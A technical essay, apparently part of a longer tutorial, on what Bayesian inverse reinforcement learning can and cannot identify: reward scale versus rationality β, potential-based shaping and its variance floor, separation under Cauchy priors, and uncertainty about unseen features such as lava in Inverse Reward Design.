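Simulated experiments often supply the correct scale in advance. In the main experiments of Bajgar and colleagues, the learner uses the same β that generated the demonstrations. In two continuous tasks, they also start the prior's standard deviation at roughly the size of the task's rewards, 50 for a simulated spacecraft landing and 1 for highway driving. Someone who studies real people has no such β to copy and may not know the size of the rewards either.

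### Noise alone does not reveal scale

A demonstrator's mistakes reveal the scale of the reward only if they become rarer as the stakes rise. Suppose a demonstrator takes the best action 90% of the time and otherwise picks one of the others, regardless of how much worse they are. The frequency of mistakes then doesn't depend on the size of d, so scale is again a flat direction.

Skalse and Abate prove that if a demonstrator model gives every action a positive probability, varies continuously with the reward and is unaffected by positive rescaling, then it predicts the same policy for every reward. Shrinking any reward towards zero leaves the predicted policy unchanged, so by continuity that policy must equal the one for the zero reward. All rewards therefore share one policy. The theorem does not apply to the 90% demonstrator because its behavior changes abruptly when d crosses zero. Any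 useful model without such jumps must connect scale to noise somewhere, so replacing the Boltzmann model with a smooth alternative would not remove that assumption.

### What a wrong β does

A wrong β is harmless for some purposes. Skalse and Abate show that if a learner knows a Boltzmann demonstrator's full policy but assumes the wrong β, the learned reward still ranks all policies in that environment correctly, because the error only rescales the reward.

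With few demonstrations and a prior, the error does more than rescale d. The mean in the second row of the table above is 0.31, but it would be 0.23 if changing β from 1 to 5 only divided d by five. The prior has a fixed width in units of reward, so at β = 5 it allows a much wider range of βd and pulls the estimate less strongly towards zero. As a result, the average βd is 1.57 at β = 5, compared with 1.16 at β = 1.

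Bajgar and colleagues tested how assuming the wrong β affects the learner. They chose four values of β, which produced demonstrators ranging from random to optimal in small grid environments, and fitted each demonstrator's data under all four. They then compared the probabilities that the learner and the demonstrator gave to the optimal action. With little data, the learner did best when it assumed a noisier demonstrator than the real one, and overall a slight underestimate of β did less harm than an overestimate. This may be partly because the prior has more influence at low β. Since the comparison measures predicted actions, it is not evidence that a low β gives a better estimate of the reward's scale.

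The harmless case also requires a single β for all the choices. Suppose one person chooses the better of two routes 73% of the time, and another chooses the better of two parking spaces 95% of the time. These percentages correspond to βd = 1 and βd = 3. If both people have the same β, the parking spaces differ by three times as much reward as the routes. If the second person's β is three times the first's, the two differences are equal. Assuming the wrong ratio between the βs therefore changes which things appear to matter most.

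*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) analyzes a baseline method with this risk. The method assumes that all demonstrators share one reward, and it fixes each demonstrator's β before fitting, possibly from a declared level of suboptimality. If the β values were fitted instead, the data could determine their ratios wherever the demonstrators face the same choices, but not their overall scale.

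A single demonstrator may also be more careful in some states than in others. Skalse and Abate's analysis implies that a learner that assumes one fixed β can then rank policies incorrectly. The learner will still find the correct optimal policy if it knows the demonstrator's full policy and the demonstrator takes every action at least sometimes and the best actions most often.

### When every demonstrated choice is the best one

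Now suppose that the demonstrator chooses a ten times out of ten. The likelihood is P(a)¹⁰, which has no peak:

| βd | Likelihood of eight in ten, relative to its peak | Likelihood of ten in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.15 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.04 |
| 1.39 | 1 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 0.23 | 0.62 |
| 5 | 0.006 | 0.94 |
| 10 | 0.0000003 | 0.9995 |

Two mistakes are enough to make large values of βd implausible. If the demonstrator makes no mistakes, the data rule out small values but not large ones. More choices without a mistake only raise the lower limit. The likelihood reaches half its maximum at βd = 2.6 after ten such choices and at 7.3 after a thousand.

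The same thing happens in any MDP. Suppose that under some reward R every recorded action is strictly the best one available, and that the Q-value of each alternative a' is lower by a gap g(a'). Under the reward cR, the probability of the recorded action is

1 / (1 + Σ_a' exp(−βc g(a'))).

Every term in the sum shrinks as c grows, so the likelihood keeps rising towards 1. Even with β fixed, the data then set no upper limit on the scale, and only the tail of the prior limits it. With β = 1 and normal priors of standard deviation 1 on each reward, the posterior mean of d is 2.3 if the demonstrator chooses a ten times out of ten. With prior standard deviations of 10, the mean is about 13. If the demonstrator chooses a eight times out of ten, the same change of prior raises the mean only from 1.16 to 1.59.

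Cleaning a data set can remove the likelihood's peak. A record with 99 choices of a and one of b puts the peak at βd = 4.6. If the analyst discards the single b as a failed demonstration, the likelihood keeps rising as βd grows.

Choices are most informative about scale when the demonstrator occasionally errs. The Fisher information from one choice about the logarithm of the scale is (βd)² P(a)(1 − P(a)). It is greatest at βd = 2.4, where the demonstrator picks the worse action about 8% of the time. A hundred such choices determine the scale to within roughly 15%. At βd = 10, the same precision takes nearly 10,000 choices.

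Statisticians call the flawless record complete separation, a problem in logistic regression, which predicts a yes-or-no outcome from a weighted sum of predictors. A one-step choice between two options has this form if the reward is a weighted sum of features. The predictors are the differences between the options' features, and the coefficients are β times the reward weights. Separation occurs when some weighted sum classifies every outcome correctly, as when every infected patient in a sample is over 25 and every uninfected one is under 25. The maximum-likelihood coefficients are then infinite.

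In 2008 Gelman and colleagues recommended independent Cauchy priors as a default for logistic regression, partly because these priors keep estimates finite under separation. A Cauchy distribution resembles a normal one in the middle but has much heavier tails. *On the Use of Cauchy Prior Distributions for Bayesian Logistic Regression* (Ghosh, Li and Mitra, 2015) examines whether the posterior mean exists under such a prior.

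If the demonstrator chooses the same option ten times in ten, the posterior mean of the reward difference d is infinite under a Cauchy prior. The likelihood is close to 1 for large d, so the posterior density falls off like the prior's, as 1/d². Computing the mean therefore requires integrating d × 1/d² = 1/d over large d, and that integral diverges. With β = 1 and a prior scale of 2.5, the recommended default for coefficients other than the intercept, the posterior probability that d exceeds 100 is about 3%. An average of draws from this posterior does not converge as more draws are added.

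Ghosh and colleagues prove the corresponding result for several coefficients with independent Cauchy priors. The posterior mean of a coefficient exists unless its predictor alone separates the outcomes, with the dividing line at zero. For rewards, such a predictor would be a feature that the demonstrator's chosen option never had less of than the alternative, or never had more of. In a simulation with 30 observations and one such predictor, the running average of its coefficient was still diverging after a million draws. Under normal priors, the averages settled quickly.

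Ghosh and colleagues conclude that, under separation, normal priors give the most reasonable coefficients and competitive predictions. This is good advice for prediction, because βd = 5 and βd = 50 both mean that the demonstrator will almost certainly choose a. But if the goal is to learn how much the demonstrator cares about a, a normal prior replaces an infinite estimate with a finite one that depends on the prior the analyst chose.

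### Putting a prior on β

An analyst who is unsure what value to give β can put a prior on it and infer it together with the reward. Bajgar and colleagues leave this for future work, but Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf did it in 2011, with independent priors on the reward and β. They note that the reward and β may become dependent in the posterior.

Write x for the product βd. It is the identified part, and β is then a coordinate along the flat direction, because once x is known, choosing β fixes d = x/β. If the priors on β and d are independent, the conditional prior is

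p(β | x) ∝ p(β) p_d(x/β) / β,

where p_d is the prior density of d and the division by β comes from the change of variables. As with any flat direction, this conditional distribution is the same before and after the demonstrations.

Suppose the analyst is sure that a is better, so that d is positive, and gives log β and log d independent N(0, 1) priors. Unlimited demonstrations then show the demonstrator choosing a 98.2% of the time, which establishes that βd = 4. The posterior median of β is 2, and its central 95% interval runs from 0.5 to 8. The interval for d is the same, but a larger β now implies a smaller d, so if β is 0.5 then d is 8. The prior interval for β was 0.14 to 7.1. The demonstrations moved it and narrowed it somewhat on a log scale, but only by revealing the product, so more choices cannot narrow it further.

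The estimates' position within that range depends on which prior is wider. If the standard deviation of log β is 0.5 and that of log d is 1, the medians are β = 1.3 and d = 3.0. Swapping the two standard deviations gives β = 3.0 and d = 1.3. An analyst with the first pair of priors would conclude that the demonstrator cares a lot about the difference between a and b, while an analyst with the second would conclude from the same data that the demonstrator is careful about small differences.

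Watching the demonstrator in a new environment also does not reveal the reward's scale if β stays the same and all the rewards are unknown. Q-values are proportional to the reward in every environment, so β and R still appear only as a product. This is consistent with Cao, Cohen and Szpruch's result that a second environment can identify a reward up to a constant. Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025) point out in *Blind Inverse Game Theory* that such results remove an additive ambiguity, whereas an unknown β creates a multiplicative one.

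A common "noninformative" prior for an unknown scale such as β has density proportional to 1/β, and it makes the posterior improper for every finite data set. As β approaches zero, the demonstrator's choices become random and the likelihood of n choices approaches (1/2)ⁿ, which is positive. The prior has infinite mass near zero, so the product of prior and likelihood does too and cannot be normalized.

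### Attempts to separate β from scale

Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf use a Dirichlet prior, which makes the rewards of all states nonnegative with a sum of one. This prior does not fully separate the reward from β, although they say that it separates the two clearly. A fixed sum still allows the differences between rewards to grow or shrink. Take five states with rewards (0.6, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) and β = 2, in a task that never ends. Halving every reward and adding 0.1 gives (0.4, 0.15, 0.15, 0.15, 0.15), which also sums to one. The added constant has no effect on behavior, and doubling β to 4 offsets the halving, so the choice probabilities stay the same.

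They also propose replacing β with a prior on how much value the demonstrated policy loses compared with the optimal one, which they find more natural to specify. But halving every reward also halves this loss, so choosing a prior on the loss still requires assuming a scale for the reward.

Virk and colleagues study two-player games in which both players choose noisily and one's gain is the other's loss. They assume that the length of the vector of reward weights is known, a normalization convention that affects reported uncertainty. Their method first estimates the ratio of the weights to the temperature, then uses the assumed length to separate the weights from the temperature. Both estimates converge to the true values under conditions that rule out other ambiguities.

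If the assumed length is wrong, the temperature estimate is wrong by the same factor. In one simulation the true length is 5 and the true temperature is 2, so assuming a length of 1 would give a temperature of about 0.4. More data would make that estimate more precise but would not correct it. The relative sizes of the weights remain accurate, which Virk and colleagues confirm in simulations with assumed lengths from a tenth to ten times the true value.

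To separate β from the scale of the reward, the analyst needs a reward difference of known size. Suppose the demonstrator also chooses between payments of $1 and $2, and takes the larger one 88% of the time. If reward is proportional to money, β is 2 per dollar. If βd = 4 for a and b, the difference between them is then $2, assuming the demonstrator chooses between a and b as carefully as between sums of money.

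## What uncertainty does potential-based shaping leave in the posterior?

If β is known, an analyst can calculate the difference between two actions' Q-values from how often the demonstrator chooses each action. But a Q-value combines the immediate reward with the value of everything that follows, and the analyst cannot tell from the choices how much each contributes. Someone who walks to a café every morning may enjoy the walk, or may only want the coffee. Potential-based shaping can move reward between the walk and the coffee without changing behavior. Shaping adds a flat direction to the posterior for every state, while an unknown scale adds only one.

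### Why shaping leaves choices unchanged

The shaping term γΦ(s') − Φ(s) adds γΦ(s') to the agent's reward when it arrives in s' and subtracts Φ(s') on the next step, when it leaves. Discounting multiplies that later subtraction by γ, so the two cancel. Only the −Φ(s) from leaving the first state remains, and it is the same whichever action the agent takes.

The Bellman equation confirms this. Suppose that shaping lowers every Q-value in state s by Φ(s). Putting Q(s, a) − Φ(s) into the equation for the shaped reward gives

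E[ R + γΦ(s') − Φ(s) + γ max_a' (Q(s', a') − Φ(s')) ] = E[ R + γ max_a' Q(s', a') ] − Φ(s) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s).

The lowered Q-values therefore satisfy the equation, which has only one bounded solution when γ is below 1. In the Boltzmann formula, every term for state s gains the same factor exp(−βΦ(s)), which cancels. Kang writes out the proof for the soft-optimal model. It works because lowering every Q-value in s' by Φ(s') lowers α log Σ exp(Q/α) by the same amount, just as it lowers the maximum.

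Shaping began as a way to speed up training by giving a learning agent extra rewards. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved that potential-based shaping never changes which policies are optimal. They also proved that any other change to the reward, apart from positive rescaling, may lead to a suboptimal policy unless one assumes more about the environment. In IRL, the demonstrations usually come from one environment with known dynamics, so the theorem does not settle whether the likelihood is also flat under other changes to the reward in that environment.

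### The converse

For a soft-optimal demonstrator, no other changes are flat. Let r(s, a) be the expected immediate reward of action a in state s, and let V(s) = α log Σ exp(Q(s, a)/α) be the value of the state. The policy then satisfies α log π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s). Writing Q as immediate reward plus discounted future value and rearranging gives

r(s, a) = α log π(a | s) + V(s) − γE[V(s')].

Suppose two rewards r₁ and r₂ produce the same policy. When we subtract one equation from the other, the log terms cancel and leave

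r₂(s, a) − r₁(s, a) = γE[Φ(s')] − Φ(s), where Φ = V₁ − V₂.

The two rewards therefore differ by shaping. This holds only if every action has positive probability, since otherwise the logarithm of its probability is infinite. A soft-optimal demonstrator with bounded rewards always meets this condition.

According to Kang, Magnac and Thesmar proved the result for the equivalent econometric model in 2002. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) proved it for soft-optimal demonstrators and showed that V can be any function of the state. Each choice of V gives exactly one reward that explains the policy. The simplest choice, V = 0, gives the reward α log π(a | s). An analyst can therefore compute a reward that fits perfectly from the demonstrator's choice probabilities, without learning anything about the division between immediate and future reward.

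The same subtraction works for a Boltzmann demonstrator if V(s) is the largest Q-value in the state. Skalse and Abate note that earlier work had not covered this model. The converse fails for an optimal demonstrator, whose choices also stay the same when the reward is rescaled or changed in many other ways.

*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) extends the result to continuous states and actions, for tasks with a fixed number of steps and rewards that may differ from step to step. In this setting, the reward can also take any value on a set of state-action pairs that the demonstrator visits with probability zero, such as a single point on a continuous line.

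### A floor under the variance

A reward on state-action pairs has |S||A| entries, where |S| is the number of states and |A| the number of actions. The action probabilities in each state sum to one, so a policy has only |S|(|A| − 1) independent values. Cao and colleagues point out that this leaves |S| free values in the reward, one for each state. A problem with 100 states and four actions has 400 reward entries, and unlimited demonstrations determine 300 combinations of them.

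If the reward is a vector with |S||A| entries, each entry can be given an independent normal prior with variance σ². The shaping changes form a subspace with |S| dimensions, so any reward is the sum of its projection onto that subspace and a remainder orthogonal to it. These two parts are independent under the prior because it is normal with the same variance in every direction. The likelihood depends only on the remainder, so the projection's posterior is exactly its prior, whatever the demonstrations are.

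The total variance of the projection is |S|σ². The posterior variances of the individual entries must add up to at least this much, so their average satisfies

average variance ≥ |S|σ² / (|S||A|) = σ²/|A|.

With σ = 10 and four actions, the floor is 25, or a root-mean-square standard deviation of 5. Even unlimited demonstrations can therefore at most halve the typical uncertainty about an entry. With one state, two actions and σ = 1, the floor is 0.5, which is why the standard deviation of r_a in the earlier example never fell below 0.707.

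If the prior variances differ, the same argument applies once each entry is divided by its prior standard deviation. The ratio of posterior to prior variance, averaged over the entries, is then at least 1/|A|.

The floor falls as the number of actions grows. With σ = 10 and 100 actions, it is 1. The drop comes from the prior, not from demonstrations revealing more about the flat part. Independent priors on 100 rewards already imply that their average lies within about 1 of the prior mean, and the demonstrations don't change that belief.

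The minimum average variance is higher if the reward can also depend on the next state. In a fixed environment, behavior depends only on the expected reward of each state-action pair, so the likelihood is also flat along any change that preserves these expectations. Suppose each of four actions can lead to three different next states. Each state then has 12 reward entries, but the demonstrations still determine only three combinations of them. With σ = 10, the average variance cannot fall below 75, which corresponds to a root-mean-square standard deviation of 8.7. Skalse and Abate mention that analyses of narrower reward functions do not capture this extra structure.

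### Why the uncertainty is shared between states

In an environment with two states, two actions (stay and switch) and γ = 0.9, raising Φ(1) by 10 changes three rewards. The reward for staying in state 1 falls by 1, the reward for switching out of it falls by 10, and the reward for switching into it from state 2 rises by 9. These changes leave every choice probability the same. The likelihood is therefore flat along a single direction that involves rewards in both states, and those rewards are correlated in the posterior.

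If all four rewards have independent priors with mean 0 and standard deviation 10, the projection gives the following standard deviations (SD):

| Quantity | SD before | SD after unlimited demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for staying in state 1 | 10 | 5.0 |
| Reward for switching from state 1 | 10 | 8.7 |
| Staying in state 1 minus staying in state 2 | 14.1 | 0.74 |
| Staying minus switching, in state 1 | 14.1 | 6.7 |
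| Value of always staying, starting in state 1 | 100 | 50 |
| Value of always switching, starting in state 1 | 71 | 50 |
| Difference between these two values | 123 | 0 |

The rewards in state 2 have the same standard deviations as those in state 1, so the average variance is 50, which equals the floor. A table of 95% intervals would give each reward for staying a margin of about ±9.8. Someone who treated the two rewards as independent would calculate a standard deviation of 7.1 for their difference, which is almost ten times too large.

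The 0.74 still depends on the prior, and doubling σ raises it to 1.5. Changing the difference between the two rewards for staying by 1 requires potentials that differ by 10. This changes each reward for switching by at least 9 if the change is spread evenly between them, and the prior makes such large changes improbable.

In the one-step example, unlimited choices determined the difference between two actions' rewards. The fourth row shows that they don't here, because a demonstrator who prefers to stay in state 1 may receive more reward for staying, or may want to avoid what follows from state 2. Cao and colleagues regard separating immediate from future rewards as the fundamental challenge of IRL.

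The zero in the last row does not depend on the prior. Shaping lowers the value of both policies by Φ(1), so their difference stays the same. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) proves this for any two policies, provided the dynamics and discount factor do not change. An analyst who only wants to know which policy the demonstrator would prefer in this environment can ignore the floor. Judging that comparison from the posterior for either policy's value alone would greatly overstate the uncertainty that remains after the demonstrations.

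### What a state-only reward assumes

Many implementations let the reward depend only on the current state, which rules out most shaping. A shaping change depends only on the state if, and only if, every action available in that state gives the same expected potential E[Φ(s')]. In the two-state example, staying in state 1 gives Φ(1) and switching gives Φ(2), so the two potentials must be equal. The only flat direction left is a constant added to every reward.

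Cao and colleagues work out when demonstrations determine a state-only reward up to a constant. If transitions are deterministic, call two states linked when some state has one action that leads to the first and another that leads to the second. The necessary and sufficient condition is that a chain of these links connects every pair of states. The same condition applies to random transitions if each state's actions produce as many linearly independent next-state distributions as there are possible next states from that state.

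The chain breaks when states alternate regularly between two kinds. Suppose a demonstrator picks one of several activities each day and one of several others each evening. The day states are linked to one another and so are the evening states, but no state leads to both kinds. With γ = 0.9, adding 0.9 to the reward of every day state and subtracting 1 from the reward of every evening state has no effect on choices, so the demonstrations cannot show whether this person values the days or the evenings more.

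Where the chain is complete, the assumption changes the posterior substantially. In the earlier example of 100 states and four actions, with σ = 10, the root-mean-square standard deviation cannot fall below 5 if rewards can depend on the action. A state-only reward has 100 entries and one flat direction, so this figure can fall to 1. The data are the same in both cases, so the extra certainty comes entirely from assuming that actions do not directly affect the reward.

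Demonstrations can sometimes show that this assumption is false. In the two-state example, a state-only reward means that a demonstrator who prefers to stay in state 1 must prefer to leave state 2. If it chooses to stay 73% of the time in state 1, it must choose to stay 27% of the time in state 2. But a Boltzmann demonstrator with β = 1 would stay 73% of the time in both if the states were equally good and switching reduced its reward by 1. A state-only model cannot represent that penalty. After 500 choices in each state, its posterior for the difference between the two states' rewards is 0 ± 0.07, and it predicts that the demonstrator chooses at random.

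That posterior is correct about the states but describes the demonstrator badly. Its narrow width does not indicate the error, but comparing predicted with observed choices would reveal it. Even a good fit would not establish that the reward depends only on the state, since every shaped version of the same reward fits equally well.

Less restrictive assumptions can also remove flat directions. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of two features, one for being in state 1 and one for switching. No combination of these features amounts to shaping, so the demonstrations determine both weights, and therefore the penalty for switching. For soft-optimal demonstrators whose rewards are weighted sums of features, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that the flat directions are those in which the Fisher information is zero, and that they are the same at every value of the weights. An analyst can therefore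 find them before knowing the reward. In the two-feature example, the absence of flat directions still depends on having the right features, which requires that staying in state 2 have a reward of exactly zero.

Adversarial IRL, introduced by Fu and colleagues in 2017, tries to separate the reward from the potential. It trains a classifier to distinguish the demonstrator's transitions from those of a learned policy, and builds the classifier's score from a reward term and a shaping term. Kang shows that when transitions are deterministic, even perfect training gives a score equal to log π(a | s), which we already know from the demonstrator's choice frequencies. Extracting a reward from that score requires a state-only reward, deterministic transitions and a condition on how the states connect. Cao and colleagues add that the original paper did not state precisely what role actions play in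 that condition, and that its result is false on some readings.

### Constant shifts and tasks that end

Adding a constant c to every reward is shaping with Φ = −c/(1 − γ) in every state, so the likelihood is always flat in c when the task never ends. If the agent can end the task early, the constant affects behavior, because the agent receives it more times in a longer episode.

Suppose a demonstrator can continue or quit at each step, and quitting ends the task. With γ = 0.9, β = 1 and both rewards equal to 0, it continues half the time. Adding 1 to both rewards makes continuing forever worth 10 and quitting worth 1, so it continues 99.99% of the time. If we instead subtract 1 from both rewards, it continues 29% of the time.

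Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, explains the general problem. In an N-step episode from s₀ to s_N, the shaping rewards add up to γ^N Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀). The agent cannot affect the second term, but the first depends on where and when the episode ends. In one of his examples, an agent can finish in a state with reward 0 and potential 1,000, or in one with reward 100 and potential 10. At γ = 0.9, the shaped rewards are 900 and 109, so the agent prefers the wrong state. Setting Φ to zero wherever an episode ends prevents this.

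Under that rule, there is still one flat direction for every state where the demonstrator acts. In the continue-or-quit example, raising the reward for quitting by 1 and the reward for continuing by 0.1 does not change the choice probabilities. The variance floor is therefore unchanged, although the constant shift is no longer a flat direction. If the reward depends only on the state, so that continuing and quitting always have the same reward, no flat direction remains and the choices fully determine the reward.

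This result assumes that the value after the task ends is known to be zero, which may be reasonable for a board game. When a shopper leaves a store, however, the rest of the day has some value, and an analyst who codes the exit as the end of the task assumes that value is zero. If the model instead includes a final state with an unknown reward, the likelihood is again flat when a constant is added to every reward, including that one. Stopping the recording of a continuing task does not make a constant shift informative, because the demonstrator's own task has not ended.

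With a fixed deadline, every episode has the same length, so demonstrations still don't identify a constant added to every reward, but choices near the deadline can reveal immediate rewards. In a two-step version of the stay-or-switch example with nothing to gain afterwards, the last choice depends only on the immediate rewards of staying and switching. The first choice then reveals which state is worth more at the last step. Cao and colleagues prove that such behavior determines the reward up to a constant if the demonstrator's actions can sufficiently change how much time it spends in each state. Their result also requires that the reward be the same at every step and that the analyst know the deadline and any final reward. If the reward may change from step to step, demonstrations again fail to identify the shaping directions.

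Language models are a case in which each episode is very short. Treat the prompt as the state, the whole response as the action, and assume that the model is soft-optimal. Nothing follows the response, so the formula for r(s, a) with γ = 0 becomes

r(prompt, response) = α log π(response | prompt) + V(prompt).

V(prompt) can be any number and can differ between prompts. If the model is twice as likely to give response A as response B to the same prompt, then A's reward is higher by α log 2, or about 0.69α. But we can't tell from the model's outputs whether a response to one prompt has a higher reward than a response to another. Scoring each token (a word or part of one) separately doesn't help, because with γ = 1 and zero potential at the end of the response, shaping moves reward between tokens and changes the total by −Φ(prompt), which is the same for every response to that prompt.

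An analyst who puts independent priors with a standard deviation of 10 on the rewards of a million possible responses to a prompt implicitly assumes that their average reward is within about 0.01 of the prior mean. Comparisons of rewards across prompts will then look very precise in the posterior, but all of that precision comes from the prior.

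## What does the posterior say about features that never appear in the demonstrations?

An analyst usually wants an inferred reward to apply in places the demonstrator never visited. A separate number for every state is no help there, so many methods describe states by features, such as the type of terrain, and assume that the reward is a weighted sum of them:

R(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + … + w_kφ_k(s).

Here φᵢ(s) is the value of feature i in state s, and wᵢ is its weight. Demonstrations provide evidence about the weights, which determine the reward of any state whose features the analyst can compute.

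Suppose a person teaches a robot by walking across a map of dirt and grass, and the robot later comes to lava. How uncertain the robot should be about the weight of lava depends on why the demonstrations contain none. There may have been no lava on the map, the demonstrator may have walked around it, or the analyst may have left lava off the list of features. A related problem arises when a feature does appear, but only ever together with another one. Starting from independent N(0, 1) priors, the posterior for one weight in each situation is:

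| Situation | What the demonstrations establish | Mean | SD |
|---|---|---|---|
| The environment does not contain the feature | Nothing about its weight | 0 | 1 |
| The demonstrator could have reached the feature but avoided it (idealized) | The weight is not positive | −0.80 | 0.60 |
| The feature always occurs together with another | The two weights add up to 2 | 1 | 0.71 |
| The representation does not contain the feature | Nothing, because the model has no such weight | 0 | 0 |

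A feature absent from the environment and a feature missing from the representation both have weights with a posterior mean of 0, so a planner that uses only the mean treats them alike. The demonstrations provide no information about either weight, but the first keeps its prior standard deviation, while the second has a standard deviation of 0 because the model leaves it out.

### Features the demonstrator could not affect

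If the demonstrator cannot reach any lava, the weight of lava drops out of every Q-value, so it is a flat direction and keeps its conditional prior. With independent priors, its distribution stays N(0, 1) after any number of demonstrations.

If the prior treats feature weights as dependent, demonstrations can still shift the posterior for the weight of a feature that never appears in them. Suppose the analyst's prior gives the weights of lava and grass a correlation of 0.5, and the demonstrations, which never include lava, establish that grass has a weight of −2. The posterior for lava's weight then has mean −1 and standard deviation 0.87. The shift comes from the analyst's belief that people who dislike one terrain tend to dislike others.

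Demonstrations may also provide no evidence about a feature's weight even when the feature appears constantly. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that if the state includes a variable that evolves on its own, whatever the agent does, no number of experts can identify an arbitrary reward, even up to a constant. For example, a commuter's record may include a hundred rainy days, but it contains no evidence about how much the commuter minds rain, because it rains just as much whatever the commuter does. The record could contain evidence about a feature for being outdoors in the rain, because the commuter could have stayed inside.

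### What avoidance reveals

Suppose the demonstrator could have crossed lava on a route that was otherwise just as good, but walked around it. If the demonstrator is perfectly optimal, the weight of lava is not positive. The posterior is then the negative half of the normal prior, with mean −√(2/π) = −0.80 and standard deviation √(1 − 2/π) = 0.60.

The demonstrations determine only the sign, since the likelihood is the same at −1 as at −3 or −300. The posterior favors −1 over −3 by a factor of 55 because the prior did. If the prior has a standard deviation of 10, the posterior mean becomes −8.0 and the posterior standard deviation becomes 6.0.

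This one-sidedness holds for any feature that an optimal policy avoids. If the policy never touches lava, lowering lava's weight leaves the policy's return unchanged and can only lower the returns of alternatives, so the policy stays optimal however low the weight goes. *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes each comparison with an alternative as restricting the weights to one side of a plane. With the other weights fixed, these planes limit an avoided feature's weight only from above.

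A demonstrator who takes a longer path to avoid lava reveals more about lava's weight. If each step has a reward of −1 and an optimal demonstrator walks three extra steps, the weight must be at most −3. Under the N(0, 1) prior, the posterior then has a mean of −3.28 and a standard deviation of 0.27. Under a prior with standard deviation 10, the same detour gives a mean of −10.0 and a standard deviation of 5.5. The first posterior is narrow because its prior made weights much below −3 very improbable, not because the detour measured the weight precisely.

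Boltzmann demonstrators can make mistakes, so repeated avoidance adds evidence. At β = 1, with two equally long routes, the demonstrator avoids lava with probability 1/(1 + e^w). After ten avoidances in a row, the posterior has a mean of −1.71 and a standard deviation of 0.66. The likelihood is one-sided, which is also why the scale of the reward was hard to determine for a demonstrator who never errs. A demonstrator with a true lava weight of −100 would also avoid lava all ten times, but the posterior gives weights below −4 a total probability of only about 0.1%.

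To learn how bad lava is, an observer needs to see the demonstrator accept some lava or some risk of it. Suppose a path beside the lava saves one step but has a 10% chance of slipping in. An optimal demonstrator who takes that path must give lava a weight of at least −10, even if the demonstrations contain no slips.

Vuorio and colleagues point out that IRL methods can penalize every unvisited state equally. If an algorithm returns a single such reward, a state the expert avoided may look as bad as one the expert never had reason to enter.

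### Why avoidance depends on the alternatives

The evidence from avoidance lies in what the demonstrator could have done, and a list of visited states doesn't contain that information. Suppose ten recorded walks all follow the same dirt path. Each step costs 1, β = 1, and each walk is a choice between that path and one route across lava. The posterior for the weight of lava depends on the rest of the map:

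| Route across the lava | Mean | SD |
|---|---|---|
| As long as the dirt path | −1.71 | 0.66 |
| Six steps longer than the dirt path | −0.04 | 0.98 |
| Blocked by a wall | 0 | 1 |

When the lava route is six steps longer, even a demonstrator who is indifferent to lava would avoid it 99.8% of the time, so avoiding it is hardly evidence of dislike. When a wall blocks the route, the demonstrator has no choice to make, and an analyst who overlooks the wall would conclude without evidence that the demonstrator dislikes lava. Inference from avoidance therefore needs a model of the dynamics, which specifies the actions available in each state and where they lead.

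*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) takes this reasoning further by using no recorded behavior. Alice has been walking around a room with a fragile vase in the middle. A robot arrives and sees that the vase is intact. Its algorithm simulates what Alice might have done under different rewards and finds that, if she didn't care about the vase, most ways of reaching her goal would have broken it. The algorithm infers a negative weight for broken vases, and the robot walks around the vase though nobody told it to.

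Shah and colleagues assume that the robot knows the dynamics, because otherwise it could hardly tell which features of the room were due to Alice. Their method fails in one room, where the vase is far from any sensible route to Alice's goal. The algorithm infers a weight close to zero for the vase, and the robot breaks it on the way to its own goal. If the robot doesn't know where Alice started, some of her possible routes pass the vase, so the fact that it is intact is again evidence about her preferences.

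The failure is partly due to the algorithm returning only a single estimate. An estimate of zero can mean either that Alice is indifferent to vases or that the algorithm learned nothing about them. In a posterior, indifference would appear as a narrow distribution around zero, while a lack of evidence would leave the distribution as wide as the prior.

### Features that always occur together

If two features always appear together in equal amounts, only the sum of their weights affects the likelihood. In the two-action example, by contrast, choices revealed the difference between the two rewards but not their mean. If w₁ and w₂ have independent N(0, 1) priors and the demonstrations establish that w₁ + w₂ = 2, each weight has posterior mean 1 and standard deviation 0.71. The difference w₁ − w₂ keeps its prior standard deviation of 1.41.

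As before, unequal priors change how the total is divided between the two weights. If w₂ has a prior variance of 4 instead of 1, the posterior means become 0.4 for w₁ and 1.6 for w₂.

The same ambiguity arises in an experiment by Shah and colleagues with a toy train that stops unless someone gives it a new battery. By the time the robot arrives, one battery is gone and the train is running. The algorithm infers both that Alice wants the train to run and that she dislikes batteries, because the two preferences are nearly indistinguishable given what the robot sees. Inferring the dislike is a harmless mistake while batteries are useful only for the train, but it would matter in a house where the robot could also throw batteries away.

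### Inverse Reward Design

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) is an early demonstration of how to stay uncertain about something unseen. Its robot learns from a reward function that a designer wrote with a map of dirt, grass and targets in mind, without thinking of lava. A robot that takes the written reward literally finds no penalty for lava and may drive through it.

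Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat the written reward as evidence about the intended one. A designer whose true weights are w chooses the written weights w̃ with probability proportional to

exp(β × the expected true reward of the behavior that w̃ produces in the design environment).

This formula depends only on behavior in the design environment. That environment has no lava, so the true weight of lava is always multiplied by zero and keeps its prior. The written weight of zero therefore gives no information about whether lava is harmless. Computing the posterior exactly takes too much computation, because the normalizing constant requires planning for every reward the designer could have written. One of the paper's approximations amounts to running Bayesian IRL on β imagined demonstrations of the behavior that the written reward produces.

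The experiments use a grid called Lavaland. The design maps are 70% dirt and 30% grass, and in the test maps 5% of the cells are lava. One robot maximizes the written reward. The other draws samples from the posterior and plans for the worst case among them, a form of risk-averse planning. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues count the share of runs in which each robot enters a lava cell, under four conditions:

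- The robot has an indicator for lava, which was always zero in the design environment.
- The robot has two terrain sensors that always agreed in the design environment. On the test maps, lava looks like grass to one sensor and like a target to the other.
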